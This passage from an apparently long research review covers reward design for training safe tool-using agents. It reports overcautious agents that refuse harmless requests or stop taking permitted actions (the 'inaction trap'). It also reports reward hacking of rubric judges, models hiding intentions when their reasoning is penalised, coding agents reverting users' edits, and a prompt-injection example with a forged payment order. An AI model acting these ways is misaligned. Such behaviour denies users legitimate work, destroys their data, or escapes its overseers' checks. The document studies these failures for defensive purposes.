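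Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen. Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a knockout tournament, in which the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the group. The tournament needed 14 comparisons for eight attempts, and the trained agent's average win rate in travel planning was 32.5%, compared with 32.9% when the judge compared every pair.

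Judges also tend to favour attempts in one position. In one MOSAIC run, GPT-4o preferred whichever attempt came first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, so the bias favours no attempt on average, but it still adds noise to each group. Zhang and colleagues instead run each comparison in both orders and add the scores.

### From six verdicts to four advantages

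Suppose the task is to send a supplier's confidential record to a competitor. All four attempts are well formed and short, so the format and length terms make no difference.

| Attempt | Verdicts | r_align | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 3 wins | 3 | +1.41 |
| Opens the record, then refuses | 2 wins, 1 loss | 2 | +0.47 |
| Opens and sends the record | 1 tie, 2 losses | 0.5 | −0.94 |
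| Opens and sends the record | 1 tie, 2 losses | 0.5 | −0.94 |

The ranking reflects timing, but GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the second attempt, the command that opened the record gets the same +0.47 as the refusal that followed it. The command still becomes less likely overall if the situations were similar across attempts, because the three advantages it receives add up to −1.41.

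That depends on the early refusal. If the first attempt had also sent the record, the late refusal would have won all three comparisons. Its advantage would be +1.73, each of the others would have −0.58, and the four attempts' effects on the opening command would cancel.

A formatting fault can also outweigh a difference in safety. If the late refusal received no format reward and the other attempts received the full 2, the late refusal would total 2 and each attempt that sent the record would total 2.5.

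Crediting the right step for good timing requires more detailed labels. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that decides whether each of an agent's actions may go ahead. It compares each decision only with others sampled at the same step. Before any sign of danger, continuing earns +1. While asking the user a question could still prevent harm, asking earns +1 and stopping earns +0.5. At the last step where harm is preventable, only stopping earns a positive score. Someone has to label when the danger first appears and when it is too late to intervene, whereas MOSAIC's judge needs no labels.

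Agarwal and colleagues publish one group of trajectories that shows what else the judge rewards. For this group, the user asked for a summary of recent research on sound therapy.

| Attempt | r_align | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a research file and summarises it | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refuses, because the question is medical | 2 | +0.63 |
| Gives general information from memory | 1 | −0.63 |
| Lists frequency ranges from memory | 0.5 | −1.26 |

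These advantages exclude the format and length terms. Agarwal and colleagues call the refusal the preferred way to fail, because the answers from memory could contain misinformation. But the request looks harmless, and under the judge's instructions an agent should not refuse harmless tasks, so training on this group reinforces a needless refusal.

### Results by model

Agarwal and colleagues tested the agents on tasks outside the training set. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that use the same tools. The Agent Security Bench inserts malicious instructions into the user's request (direct injection) or a tool's response (indirect injection). The untrained models ran in the same plan-and-check loop as the trained ones, so the table shows the effect of training.

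| Before → after training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentHarm** | | | |
| Harm score | .18 → .09 | .09 → .08 | .06 → .09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | .74 → .87 | .86 → .89 | .94 → .88 |
| Benign tasks refused | .13 → .15 | .13 → .23 | .43 → .19 |
| **Agent Security Bench** | | | |
| Direct injections that succeeded | .55 → .42 | .46 → .29 | .19 → .28 |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | .40 → .33 | .46 → .43 | .28 → .39 |
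| Benign tasks completed | .90 → .84 | .44 → .85 | .78 → .91 |

Qwen2.5 had the clearest safety gain. Most of it came from refusing more often, since the harm score on tasks it did not refuse fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. It also completed fewer benign tasks on the Agent Security Bench, although its accuracy on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

Qwen3 nearly doubled its completion rate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer endless reasoning loops, and the length penalty probably caused much of that reduction. Before training, the model averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on benign AgentHarm tasks, and the penalty for a turn of that length is 1.93. After training, it averaged 262. The safety check can't explain the gain, because the trained model wrote one in only 0.1% of turns on AgentHarm. The trained model also refused 23% of benign AgentHarm tasks,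 up from 13% before training.

Phi-4 became less over-cautious but also less safe. It refused fewer harmful tasks, its harm score rose by half, and both kinds of injection succeeded more often. On a privacy test, it leaked information in 32% of runs, down from 38%, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

Agarwal and colleagues say the training corrected each model's main weakness. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that training moved all three models towards the judge's own level of caution. The models refused 74–94% of harmful tasks before training and 87–89% afterwards. Their refusal rates on benign tasks also moved closer together, from 13–43% to 15–23%. If this explanation is right, the training would make a model that is already more cautious than the judge less safe.

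The loop also changes a model's behaviour without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the safety check and the refusal tool, its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but its refusals of benign tasks rose from 0 to 19%. They found that the trained open models were safer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the loop, so training doesn't explain all of that difference.

### Pairwise against pointwise rewards

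Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of comparing attempts by training Qwen2.5 with a pointwise judge, which labelled each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate. They also trained a version without the separate safety check.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Direct injections succeeded | Indirect injections succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
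|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | .18 | .74 | .13 | .55 | .40 | .90 |
| Pointwise reward | .14 | .79 | .10 | .51 | .44 | .89 |
| Pairwise reward | .09 | .87 | .15 | .42 | .33 | .84 |
| No separate safety check | .12 | .59 | .07 | .49 | .24 | .94 |

Pairwise training did better than pointwise training on every safety measure, but the resulting agent also refused more benign tasks and completed fewer. Some of the safety advantage may therefore come from greater caution. The separate safety check also had mixed results. The agent without it refused far fewer harmful tasks, but it resisted indirect injections best and completed the most benign tasks.

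The ablation doesn't show that an agent can learn when to refuse only if the judge compares trajectories. On their project page, Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the weakness of scalar rewards with an early refusal and a late one that both score 0. But their pointwise judge had the same instruction that agents should refuse harmful tasks straight away. If it followed that instruction, it would approve the early refusal and reject the late one. A binary verdict can't, however, separate a late refusal from full compliance. In the supplier example, the pointwise rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and every attempt that opened the record would have an advantage of −0.58. That is arguably better than giving the late refusal +0.47. A pointwise judge with a graded scale would have made a fairer comparison.

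*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, when training models to write long reports, how a designer combines scores matters as much as the choice between scoring and comparing. The paper tests several rewards on the same model. After two epochs, pairwise comparison scored 50.57 and ordinary GRPO on rubric scores 41.20. GDPO, which normalises scores separately, reached 50.71 without any comparisons. The paper's own tournament method reached 55.09 at best, though some settings did worse than plain pairwise comparison.

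### Rules for executing, refusing or verifying

Fixed rules can replace the judge if the designer knows in advance what kind of request each training task contains. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, label every request as benign, malicious or sensitive and give a reward of 1 for the matching behaviour:

| Request | Behaviour that earns the reward |
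|---|---|
| Benign | makes a well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation |
| Malicious | makes no tool call and clearly refuses |
| Sensitive | asks the user to confirm, then acts only if the answer is yes |

During training, a simulated user answers yes or no at random, so the agent has to respect the answer. If a tool's output contains a malicious instruction, the agent must alert the user and wait. When tool calls were banned for malicious requests, the agent still tried to make them without the required tags, so Sha and colleagues added a classifier that recognises refusals.

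A 7-billion-parameter model trained against both malicious users and malicious tools rose from 0.9 to 99.9 on the researchers' own test of malicious requests and from 0 to 97.3 on sensitive ones. Ability fell more than their conclusion that utility stayed high suggests. On a public test of function calling with live data, the 7B model fell from 75.2 to 54.7 and a 14B model from 74.8 to 42.2, though both improved on the researchers' own utility test. The reward may explain the difference, since for benign requests it checks that a tool call is well formed but not that it is the right one.

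These rules give a late refusal the same zero as full compliance.

### Rubric scores: RUBAS

A pointwise reward can make that distinction if it scores the steps as well as the ending. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each trajectory on tool-use safety, argument safety (what the agent passes to its tools), response safety and helpfulness. Before training, GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the agent avoided calling a forbidden tool. A model judges whether the agent refused, and programs check the other criteria.

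If the agent meets a share p of the criteria in one dimension, weighted by importance, that dimension scores 2p − 1. The reward is the weighted average of the dimensions:

| Task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

In the supplier example, an immediate refusal meets every criterion and scores 1. If the late refusal fails on tool use but passes on arguments and response, it scores (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5)/6 = 0. An attempt that fails on all three scores −1. The advantages for the group of four are then +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, close to those from the pairwise verdicts. The rubric also ranks the immediate refusal above the late one, without pairwise comparisons, and it also gives the command that opened the record a positive advantage.

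Loye and colleagues compared their rubric with a slightly adapted version of Sha's rules. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better.

| | Average risk | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| – rules | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| – RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| – rules | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| – RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, untrained | 37.1 | 68.4 |
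| – rules | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| – RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |

Training with the rubric produced a clearly safer agent than training with the rules on the 8B model, but only a slightly safer one on the 14B model. GLM-4.7-Flash lost its ability to call tools when trained with the rules, and the same thing happened with two more seeds. That agent's low risk score is a case of the inaction trap. The training set made this more likely, since only 118 of its 2,353 tasks were benign.

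Loye and colleagues use mostly programmed checks, but an agent could still satisfy the safety criteria by omitting its reasoning altogether. They therefore subtract 0.6 if the reasoning in the final response is empty.

### Satisfying the judge instead of the requirement

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to score well with the judge without doing what the designer wants. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias. To detect it, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with a stronger judge from another model family and tracks the gap between the two scores.

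In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the problem grows when a model learns to answer medical questions. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. Using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

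MOSAIC's judge, GPT-4o, is at least separate from the agents being trained and larger than them, unlike the self-critic that failed in RLVP. But the average reward can't give the usual warning that agents are exploiting the judge, because the six comparisons always distribute six points in total. r_align therefore averages 1.5 per attempt however well or badly the agent behaves. Agarwal and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts became more consistent during training, which they interpret as convergence on a stable safety boundary, but the verdicts could also become more consistent if the agents were learning the judge's preferences.

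Their stronger reply is that the gains carried over to new tasks, tools and threats. Programs rather than a judge decide whether an injection succeeded on the Agent Security Bench and whether the agent reached the right final state on the tool-use test. Qwen2.5 improved on both, which it could not have done just by producing output that GPT-4o rates highly. The privacy results are weaker evidence because GPT-4o graded them too. Phi-4 did worse against both kinds of injection, so training on the judge's preferences won't necessarily make one model safer because it worked for another.

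Agarwal and colleagues say that having GPT-4o also read the agents' plans and safety checks improved convergence. But penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while most of the misbehaviour continues, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

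## Training on the verdicts of a policy checker: tool agents under prompt injection

MOSAIC takes its comparisons from a language model, and an agent can learn to exploit that model's errors. If the rules are explicit enough, a fixed program can supply the comparisons instead. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a gate, a program built to block forbidden tool calls while an agent works. A gate normally leaves the agent's model unchanged, so the agent keeps attempting the same calls. Yu trained the agent on the gate's decisions, teaching it to prefer its own compliant attempts to its violating ones.

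The agents in this experiment face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as an email or a file, to make an agent that reads it do something its user never requested. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against such attacks in simulated bank, travel, office and Slack accounts. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and separate programs check whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's goal was met. In one test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the file contains a message, signed with the user's name, that orders a transfer to the attacker.

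### From a written policy to a blocked call

The gate comes from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote one page for each type of account. The banking policy allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named or who already appear in the transaction history. A compiler turns each policy into rules:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
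2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
3. A program checks whether each candidate can work, repairs or discards the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
4. The compiler stores each rule with the policy sentence it came from.

The third step is necessary because the language model makes mistakes that a gate would enforce literally. A shop's policy required authenticating customers first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two authentication tools. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had a structural fault.

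Each finished rule lists the tools it covers and gives a condition for blocking or permitting a call. The gate evaluates the condition using a record of the conversation that keeps the user's messages separate from tool results. Text in a tool result never counts as the user's words, so a forged signature can't authorise a payment. In the bill example, the agent obeyed the hidden message and tried to send 50 to the attacker. The gate blocked the call because the account number was neither in the user's messages nor in the transaction history.

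The gate makes each decision in microseconds, without a language model, but its decisions are only as good as its rules. If a genuine bill contained the payee's account number, the same rule would block the payment the user wanted. The rule also allows an injected payment to anyone already in the transaction history.

### Preferences in place of a reward

To score an attempt, Yu replays it through the gate and counts the calls that the gate would block:

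r(τ) = u(τ) − λ · v(τ)

Here u(τ) is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and v(τ) is the number of forbidden calls. Unlike Shen's penalty, this one grows with each additional violation. But Yu trains only on whether the attempt succeeded and whether v(τ) is zero, not on r itself, so λ doesn't need a value. By contrast, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a rule checker's score directly as the reward.

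Yu trained Qwen3-8B as follows:

1. The model attempts each training task several times, with and without attacks, which gives 2,351 attempts.
2. Fine-tuning teaches it to imitate 158 of the attempts that succeeded without a forbidden call.
3. Yu pairs such compliant successes with attempts at the same task that contain a forbidden call, and cuts each rejected attempt just after the turn with its first forbidden call. This gives 113 pairs.
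4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs.

Of the four repair attempts, A would be preferred in two pairs, one with B and one with D. B's rejected version would end at the destructive command, so training would not penalise the sound patch that followed. The rejected text would still include the diagnosis before the command, although a similar diagnosis in A could offset the penalty on it. C, which failed without a violation, would appear in no pair, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage its mistakes. A task without any compliant success would produce no pairs.

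Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where x is the task, y⁺ the preferred attempt and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model must stay to the copy. Reducing the loss makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

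Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall even while both attempts become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), for example, preference training meant to encourage refusals of unsafe requests lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Yu adds a supervised term that works against this problem by directly raising the probability of the preferred attempt.

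Yu used offline preference training on the agent's own runs. The attempts were collected before training, so the model gets no feedback on new mistakes it makes as it changes. RLVP uses online reinforcement learning, applying penalties from hand-written rules to fresh attempts. Online training might work better. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Offline DPO raised its score on one test from 47.4% to 53.7%, while online DPO and GRPO both reached about 58%. Their experiment didn't train agents or measure violations.

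### Results on AgentDojo

Yu tested the model on 23 banking, travel and office tasks that it had not seen in training, pairing each with every attacker goal for that type of account. The gate was off, so the agent could make forbidden calls.

| Training | Attempts with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitating all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
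| Imitating compliant successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then DPO on the gate's verdicts | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The last two rows are averages over three training seeds. Imitation alone more than halved successful attacks, but DPO accounted for most of the drop in forbidden calls.

The same gate chose the training pairs and counted the violations afterwards, so the first column of results leaves out any harmful call that the gate's rules permit. The attack figures are a more independent check, because AgentDojo's own programs determine whether an attack succeeded and Yu didn't use their verdicts to train this model. However, the attackers' goals were the same in training and testing.

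The improvement held when the attack was worded differently, with violating attempts falling from 37.7% to 11.0%. It also partly carried over to a type of account left out of training. Training only on banking and travel tasks reduced violating attempts on office tasks from 34.8% to 16.7%, compared with 14.1% for a model also trained on office tasks. Most of this gain came from two tools that the travel and office accounts share. Attempts that included a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, but attempts that included a forbidden file deletion, which only the office tools allow, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

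Violating attempts fell similarly in a second model, Qwen3-4B, from 37.3% to 10.2%. But its task success also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%, so the 8B model's steady success rate doesn't show that this training preserves task success in general.

### Travel tasks the agent could no longer complete

Even for the 8B model, the average hides a large loss. Some tasks require a write, meaning that the agent must change something, for example by sending an email or creating a calendar event. Overall success on these tasks barely moved, from 21.5% to 21.1%, but the results for each type of account differed greatly in the one seed for which Yu separates them:

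| Success on tasks that require a write | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Travel | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Office | 12.9% | 23.7% |

The travel figures come from only two tasks, each combined with seven attacks, for a total of 14 attempts. The number of successful attempts fell from 9 to none. Both tasks require a calendar event, and the trained agent stopped creating events.

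Yu's explanation is that preference pairs don't include the rule behind them. If a tool appears mainly in rejected attempts, the agent can fit the pairs equally well by avoiding the tool or by following the rule. In the travel data, the agent's safe attempts contained 3 legitimate emails, while the gate blocked 120. The banking data contained no safe attempt with a legitimate money transfer, and permitted transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 test attempts. The agent kept creating files, which no rule restricts, at almost the same rate as before.

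This only partly explains the calendar events, because the safe attempts included 25 legitimate ones. Yu also tried limiting each tool's rejected examples to twice the number of its legitimate uses. Overall task success rose to 43.9%, but the agent still completed no travel task that required a write, so having examples of both kinds is necessary but not sufficient.

The gate was also wrong about one of the two tasks. It permits a calendar event only if the user's request contains a word from a list that signals a change, such as "schedule" or "update". In this task the user asks the agent to "add" an event, and "add" isn't on the list. Even before training, turning the gate on cut success on these travel tasks from 64.3% to 21.4%. The calendar task wasn't in the training data, so this error didn't cause the agent's new habit, but an agent that obeyed the gate perfectly would still have failed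 the task.

Yu also tested the agent in 41 situations where its next call to a restricted tool could be either permitted or forbidden:

| Next action | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted call | 8 | 10 |
| Forbidden call | 23 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 31 |

The agent mostly replaced forbidden calls with no call, which is a partial form of the inaction trap. It did learn some distinctions, since it made ten permitted calls, all payments or emails, and no forbidden ones. But it never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, even when this was permitted. Thirteen of the situations also occurred in the rejected training examples, so the absence of forbidden calls may overstate how well the agent would do in new situations.

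In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found another case in which preference pairs taught a simpler rule than intended. They trained models with DPO to ignore instructions planted in outside data, without using a policy. When they always planted the instruction at the end of the data, Llama-3.3-70B learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo that was often the user's request, and task success without attacks fell from 59.8% to 15.5%. When they moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, task success rose to 84.5%, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.7% before training. For a policy checker, the equivalent remedy would be more varied permitted uses of each restricted tool. Yu's rebalancing changed the proportions in the data but wasn't designed to add this variety.

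### Which attempts to reject

DPO might have reduced violations simply by teaching the model to prefer successes to failures. To test this, Yu kept the same pool of preferred attempts and changed how the rejected ones were chosen.

| Rejected attempts | Share with a violation | Cut | Violating attempts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without a violation | 0% | at a random turn | 31.9% |
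| Any failures | 55% | at a random turn | 20.2% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | at a random turn | 22.0% |
| Attempts with a forbidden call | 100% | at a random turn | 16.9% |
| Attempts with a forbidden call | 100% | after the forbidden call | 10.3% |

The figures of 22.0% and 16.9% come from one seed each, and the others are averages over three.

Training the agent to prefer successes to failures did not improve compliance when the failures contained no violations. The violation rate was 31.9%, slightly above the 28.8% from imitation alone. That experiment used only 73 pairs, but training on 73 of the gate's pairs gave a violation rate of 6.2% in one run, so the small number of pairs doesn't explain the poor result.

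Yu emphasises the fall from 31.9% to 20.2% to 10.3% as the share of violations rises from 0% to 55% to 100%. This slightly overstates the effect of selection, because only the last model also had its rejected attempts cut at the forbidden call. With random cuts for all three models, the figures are 31.9%, 20.2% and 16.9%. Selection still makes a clear difference. On the tests every model could finish, choosing violating attempts gave a rate 19.7 points lower than choosing clean failures (95% interval 8.8 to 32.7) and 7.4 points lower than choosing any failures (1.3 to 15.0).

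Training on labels for successful attacks reduced those attacks to 0.4%, about as low as training on the gate's verdicts did, but left more than twice as many violating attempts. Attack labels miss cases where the agent makes a forbidden call but fails to complete the attacker's goal.

### Where to cut a rejected attempt

The evidence for cutting at the forbidden call is weaker. Yu compared the two cuts in only one seed, where 9.2% of attempts violated the policy with the precise cut and 16.9% with the random cut. On the tests that every model finished, the rates were 6.1% and 13.0%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 17.3 points. The rate with the precise cut ranged from 6.1% to 10.0% on these tests across three seeds, so a comparison in one seed could easily overstate or understate the benefit.

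A random cut can also fall before the forbidden call, leaving a rejected example with no violation. The experiment therefore tests more than whether blame should fall on one particular step. A fairer comparison would keep the forbidden call in every rejected example and vary how much of the attempt comes after it.

Precision doesn't help with the wrong examples. Yu also cut the successful attacks just after their first write. This gave a violation rate of 20.4% on the shared tests, compared with 18.7% for a random cut. The first write in a successful attack isn't necessarily a forbidden one.

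### When success already implies compliance

Yu concludes that the gate's verdicts are most informative when success does not already imply compliance and when restricted tools appear in both permitted and forbidden uses. The travel tasks show what can happen when the second condition is poorly met.

AgentDojo meets the first condition, though not by a wide margin. Of 570 successful training attempts, 71 (about 12%) contained a forbidden call. Removing them before imitation made little difference to the violation rate, which was 28.8% with the filter and 30.8% without it. In 26 of the 71, the gate had rejected the action the user wanted. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's attempts through the gate to find such errors before training, but left the rules unchanged in these experiments.

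Successful attempts at the airline tasks of τ²-bench almost always complied with the policy. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares the final database with the expected one. A forbidden cancellation usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the attempt fails anyway. Without a gate, 10 of 189 successful attempts contained a violation, and with a gate, 1 of 152 did. In the terms of Shen's experiments, violations on these tasks rarely lead to reward.

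These counts depend on the agent and the rules as well as the benchmark. Yu and colleagues found violations in 17 of 98 successful airline runs by another model, gemma-4-26B. Cao, Driouich and Thomas found higher rates on the original τ-bench, but they also counted false statements to customers, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check.

When nearly all successes are compliant, the verdicts can still distinguish between failures, and DPO uses that information. On the airline tasks, this made the agent useless for much of its job. Most of the rejected attempts contained the kinds of booking changes that the tasks require, and after DPO the agent made no changes to the database in 60 test conversations. It had no violations and still passed 31.7% of the tests, since an agent can pass some airline tasks by correctly leaving the database alone. The untrained model, which made 3.2 changes per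 conversation, passed 21.7%. Before DPO, an agent trained by imitation had passed 40.0%, although it had seen 11 of the 20 test tasks in training.

### Leaving the gate on

Yu recommends keeping the gate after training. On AgentDojo, it blocked at least one call in 39.2% of the untrained agent's attempts and 8.8% of the trained agent's. No attack succeeded against either agent with the gate on, and task success was 32.2% for the untrained agent and 36.0% for the trained one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly argues for limiting the damage from successful attacks, since neither training nor filters will stop every manipulation.

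However, training on the gate's verdicts can miss the same violations that the gate misses. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the gate blocked every transfer to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent an injected payment to somebody already in the transaction history. The gate would also classify such a payment as compliant during the selection of training examples, so the agent could learn to imitate it. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that specific payment, but they haven't tested one.

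## Penalties in commercial coding agents: Codex and Composer

Companies that sell coding agents disclose much less about their training than the research papers do. OpenAI describes a reward that discourages destructive actions in a few sentences of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with the models behind its coding agent, Codex. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two ways its model, Composer, exploited the reward. Neither company gives a formula, so we have to infer how these rewards affect the advantages.

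### A simulated user who edits the same files

A coding agent often works in a folder that its user is also changing. If it finds an edit that it didn't make, the quickest way to continue may be to restore the old version, which destroys what the user wrote. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. A harmless-sounding request such as "reset the branch" can also lead to a Git command that discards all uncommitted work.

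When training GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI added a "user model" that made conflicting edits while the agent worked. OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting those edits. Without them, no attempt could revert a user's edit, so an algorithm that compares attempts would have no difference in this behaviour to learn from.

OpenAI trained the next model in the same way. It also added prompting to the Codex command-line program so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

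### Rewarding restraint instead of penalising harm

OpenAI's reward adds something for good behaviour, while most of the penalties in the research experiments subtract something for a violation. The two can be equivalent. Let I be 1 if the agent reverts a user's edit and 0 otherwise, and let b be the size of the bonus. Then

R_task + b · (1 − I) = (R_task − b · I) + b

The left side is the task reward plus a bonus for restraint, and the right side is the task reward minus a penalty of the same size, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every attempt, so it does not affect GRPO's advantages. For the four repair attempts, a bonus of 1 for avoiding the destructive command gives rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a penalty of 1 for using it gives 1, 0, 0 and −1. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in both cases. A bonus is therefore as likely as a penalty to teach the agent to do nothing,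 since an agent that changes nothing also earns the bonus.

The equivalence requires every attempt without a violation to earn the bonus. It would fail, for example, if the agent earned the bonus only for preserving an edit the user made, and the user made no edit in one of three successful attempts.

| Successful attempt | Reward with bonus | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
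| The user makes no edit | 1 | −0.71 | 1 | +0.71 |
| The agent keeps the user's edit | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +0.71 |
| The agent reverts the user's edit | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training with the penalty discourages only the attempt that destroyed the user's work, while the bonus also discourages the attempt without a conflict, and just as strongly.

The equivalence also fails if the algorithm uses raw rewards without a baseline. A failed attempt that reverts an edit then receives 0 under the bonus, which produces no update. Under the penalty it receives −1, which makes its actions less likely. A bonus for every turn would also differ from the penalty, because longer attempts would receive more of it.

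OpenAI's wording suggests that each rollout was judged once, as a whole. The system cards don't specify the size of the bonus, the algorithm, or whether the simulated user intervened in every attempt, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's reward was equivalent to a penalty.

### Destructive-action scores

To check the training, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The December 2025 addendum, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) report scores for successive models. Higher scores are better.

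| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.73 |

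Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna is the smallest. GPT-5.5 has two scores because OpenAI retests older models for each card, using recent snapshots.

Scores rose a good deal between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, but the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from the simulated user. The models differ in many other ways, and the cards don't include a model trained the same way but without the conflicting edits. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also introduced the extra prompting.

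The fall to 0.83 is also hard to interpret because the prompting changed. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with cautionary prompts, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when it had no such prompts, while also making it more autonomous. Sol's lower score may therefore mean that training didn't fully make up for the missing prompts, rather than that the model itself had become more destructive.

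The July card adds a stricter measure, close to safe completion, which requires the agent to finish a difficult task correctly without overwriting protected data. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Sol overwrote data more often than GPT-5.5. But if the scores are shares of attempts, Sol did the task correctly in 53% of the attempts that left the data intact, compared with half for GPT-5.5.

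In a different test, agents had to undo their own changes after a long session without losing the user's work:

| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the main test but worse on both of these measures. Leaving a conflicting edit alone is apparently a different skill from working out who made which changes. OpenAI also trained agents on this second skill by having them revert their own changes while preserving a simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 improved greatly at reverting, but its score for preserving the user's work was still only 0.57.

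### Warnings before the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also estimated how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary coding work. It took the beginnings of real internal coding sessions and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each produce the next turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so no real systems could be damaged. A monitor then rated each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

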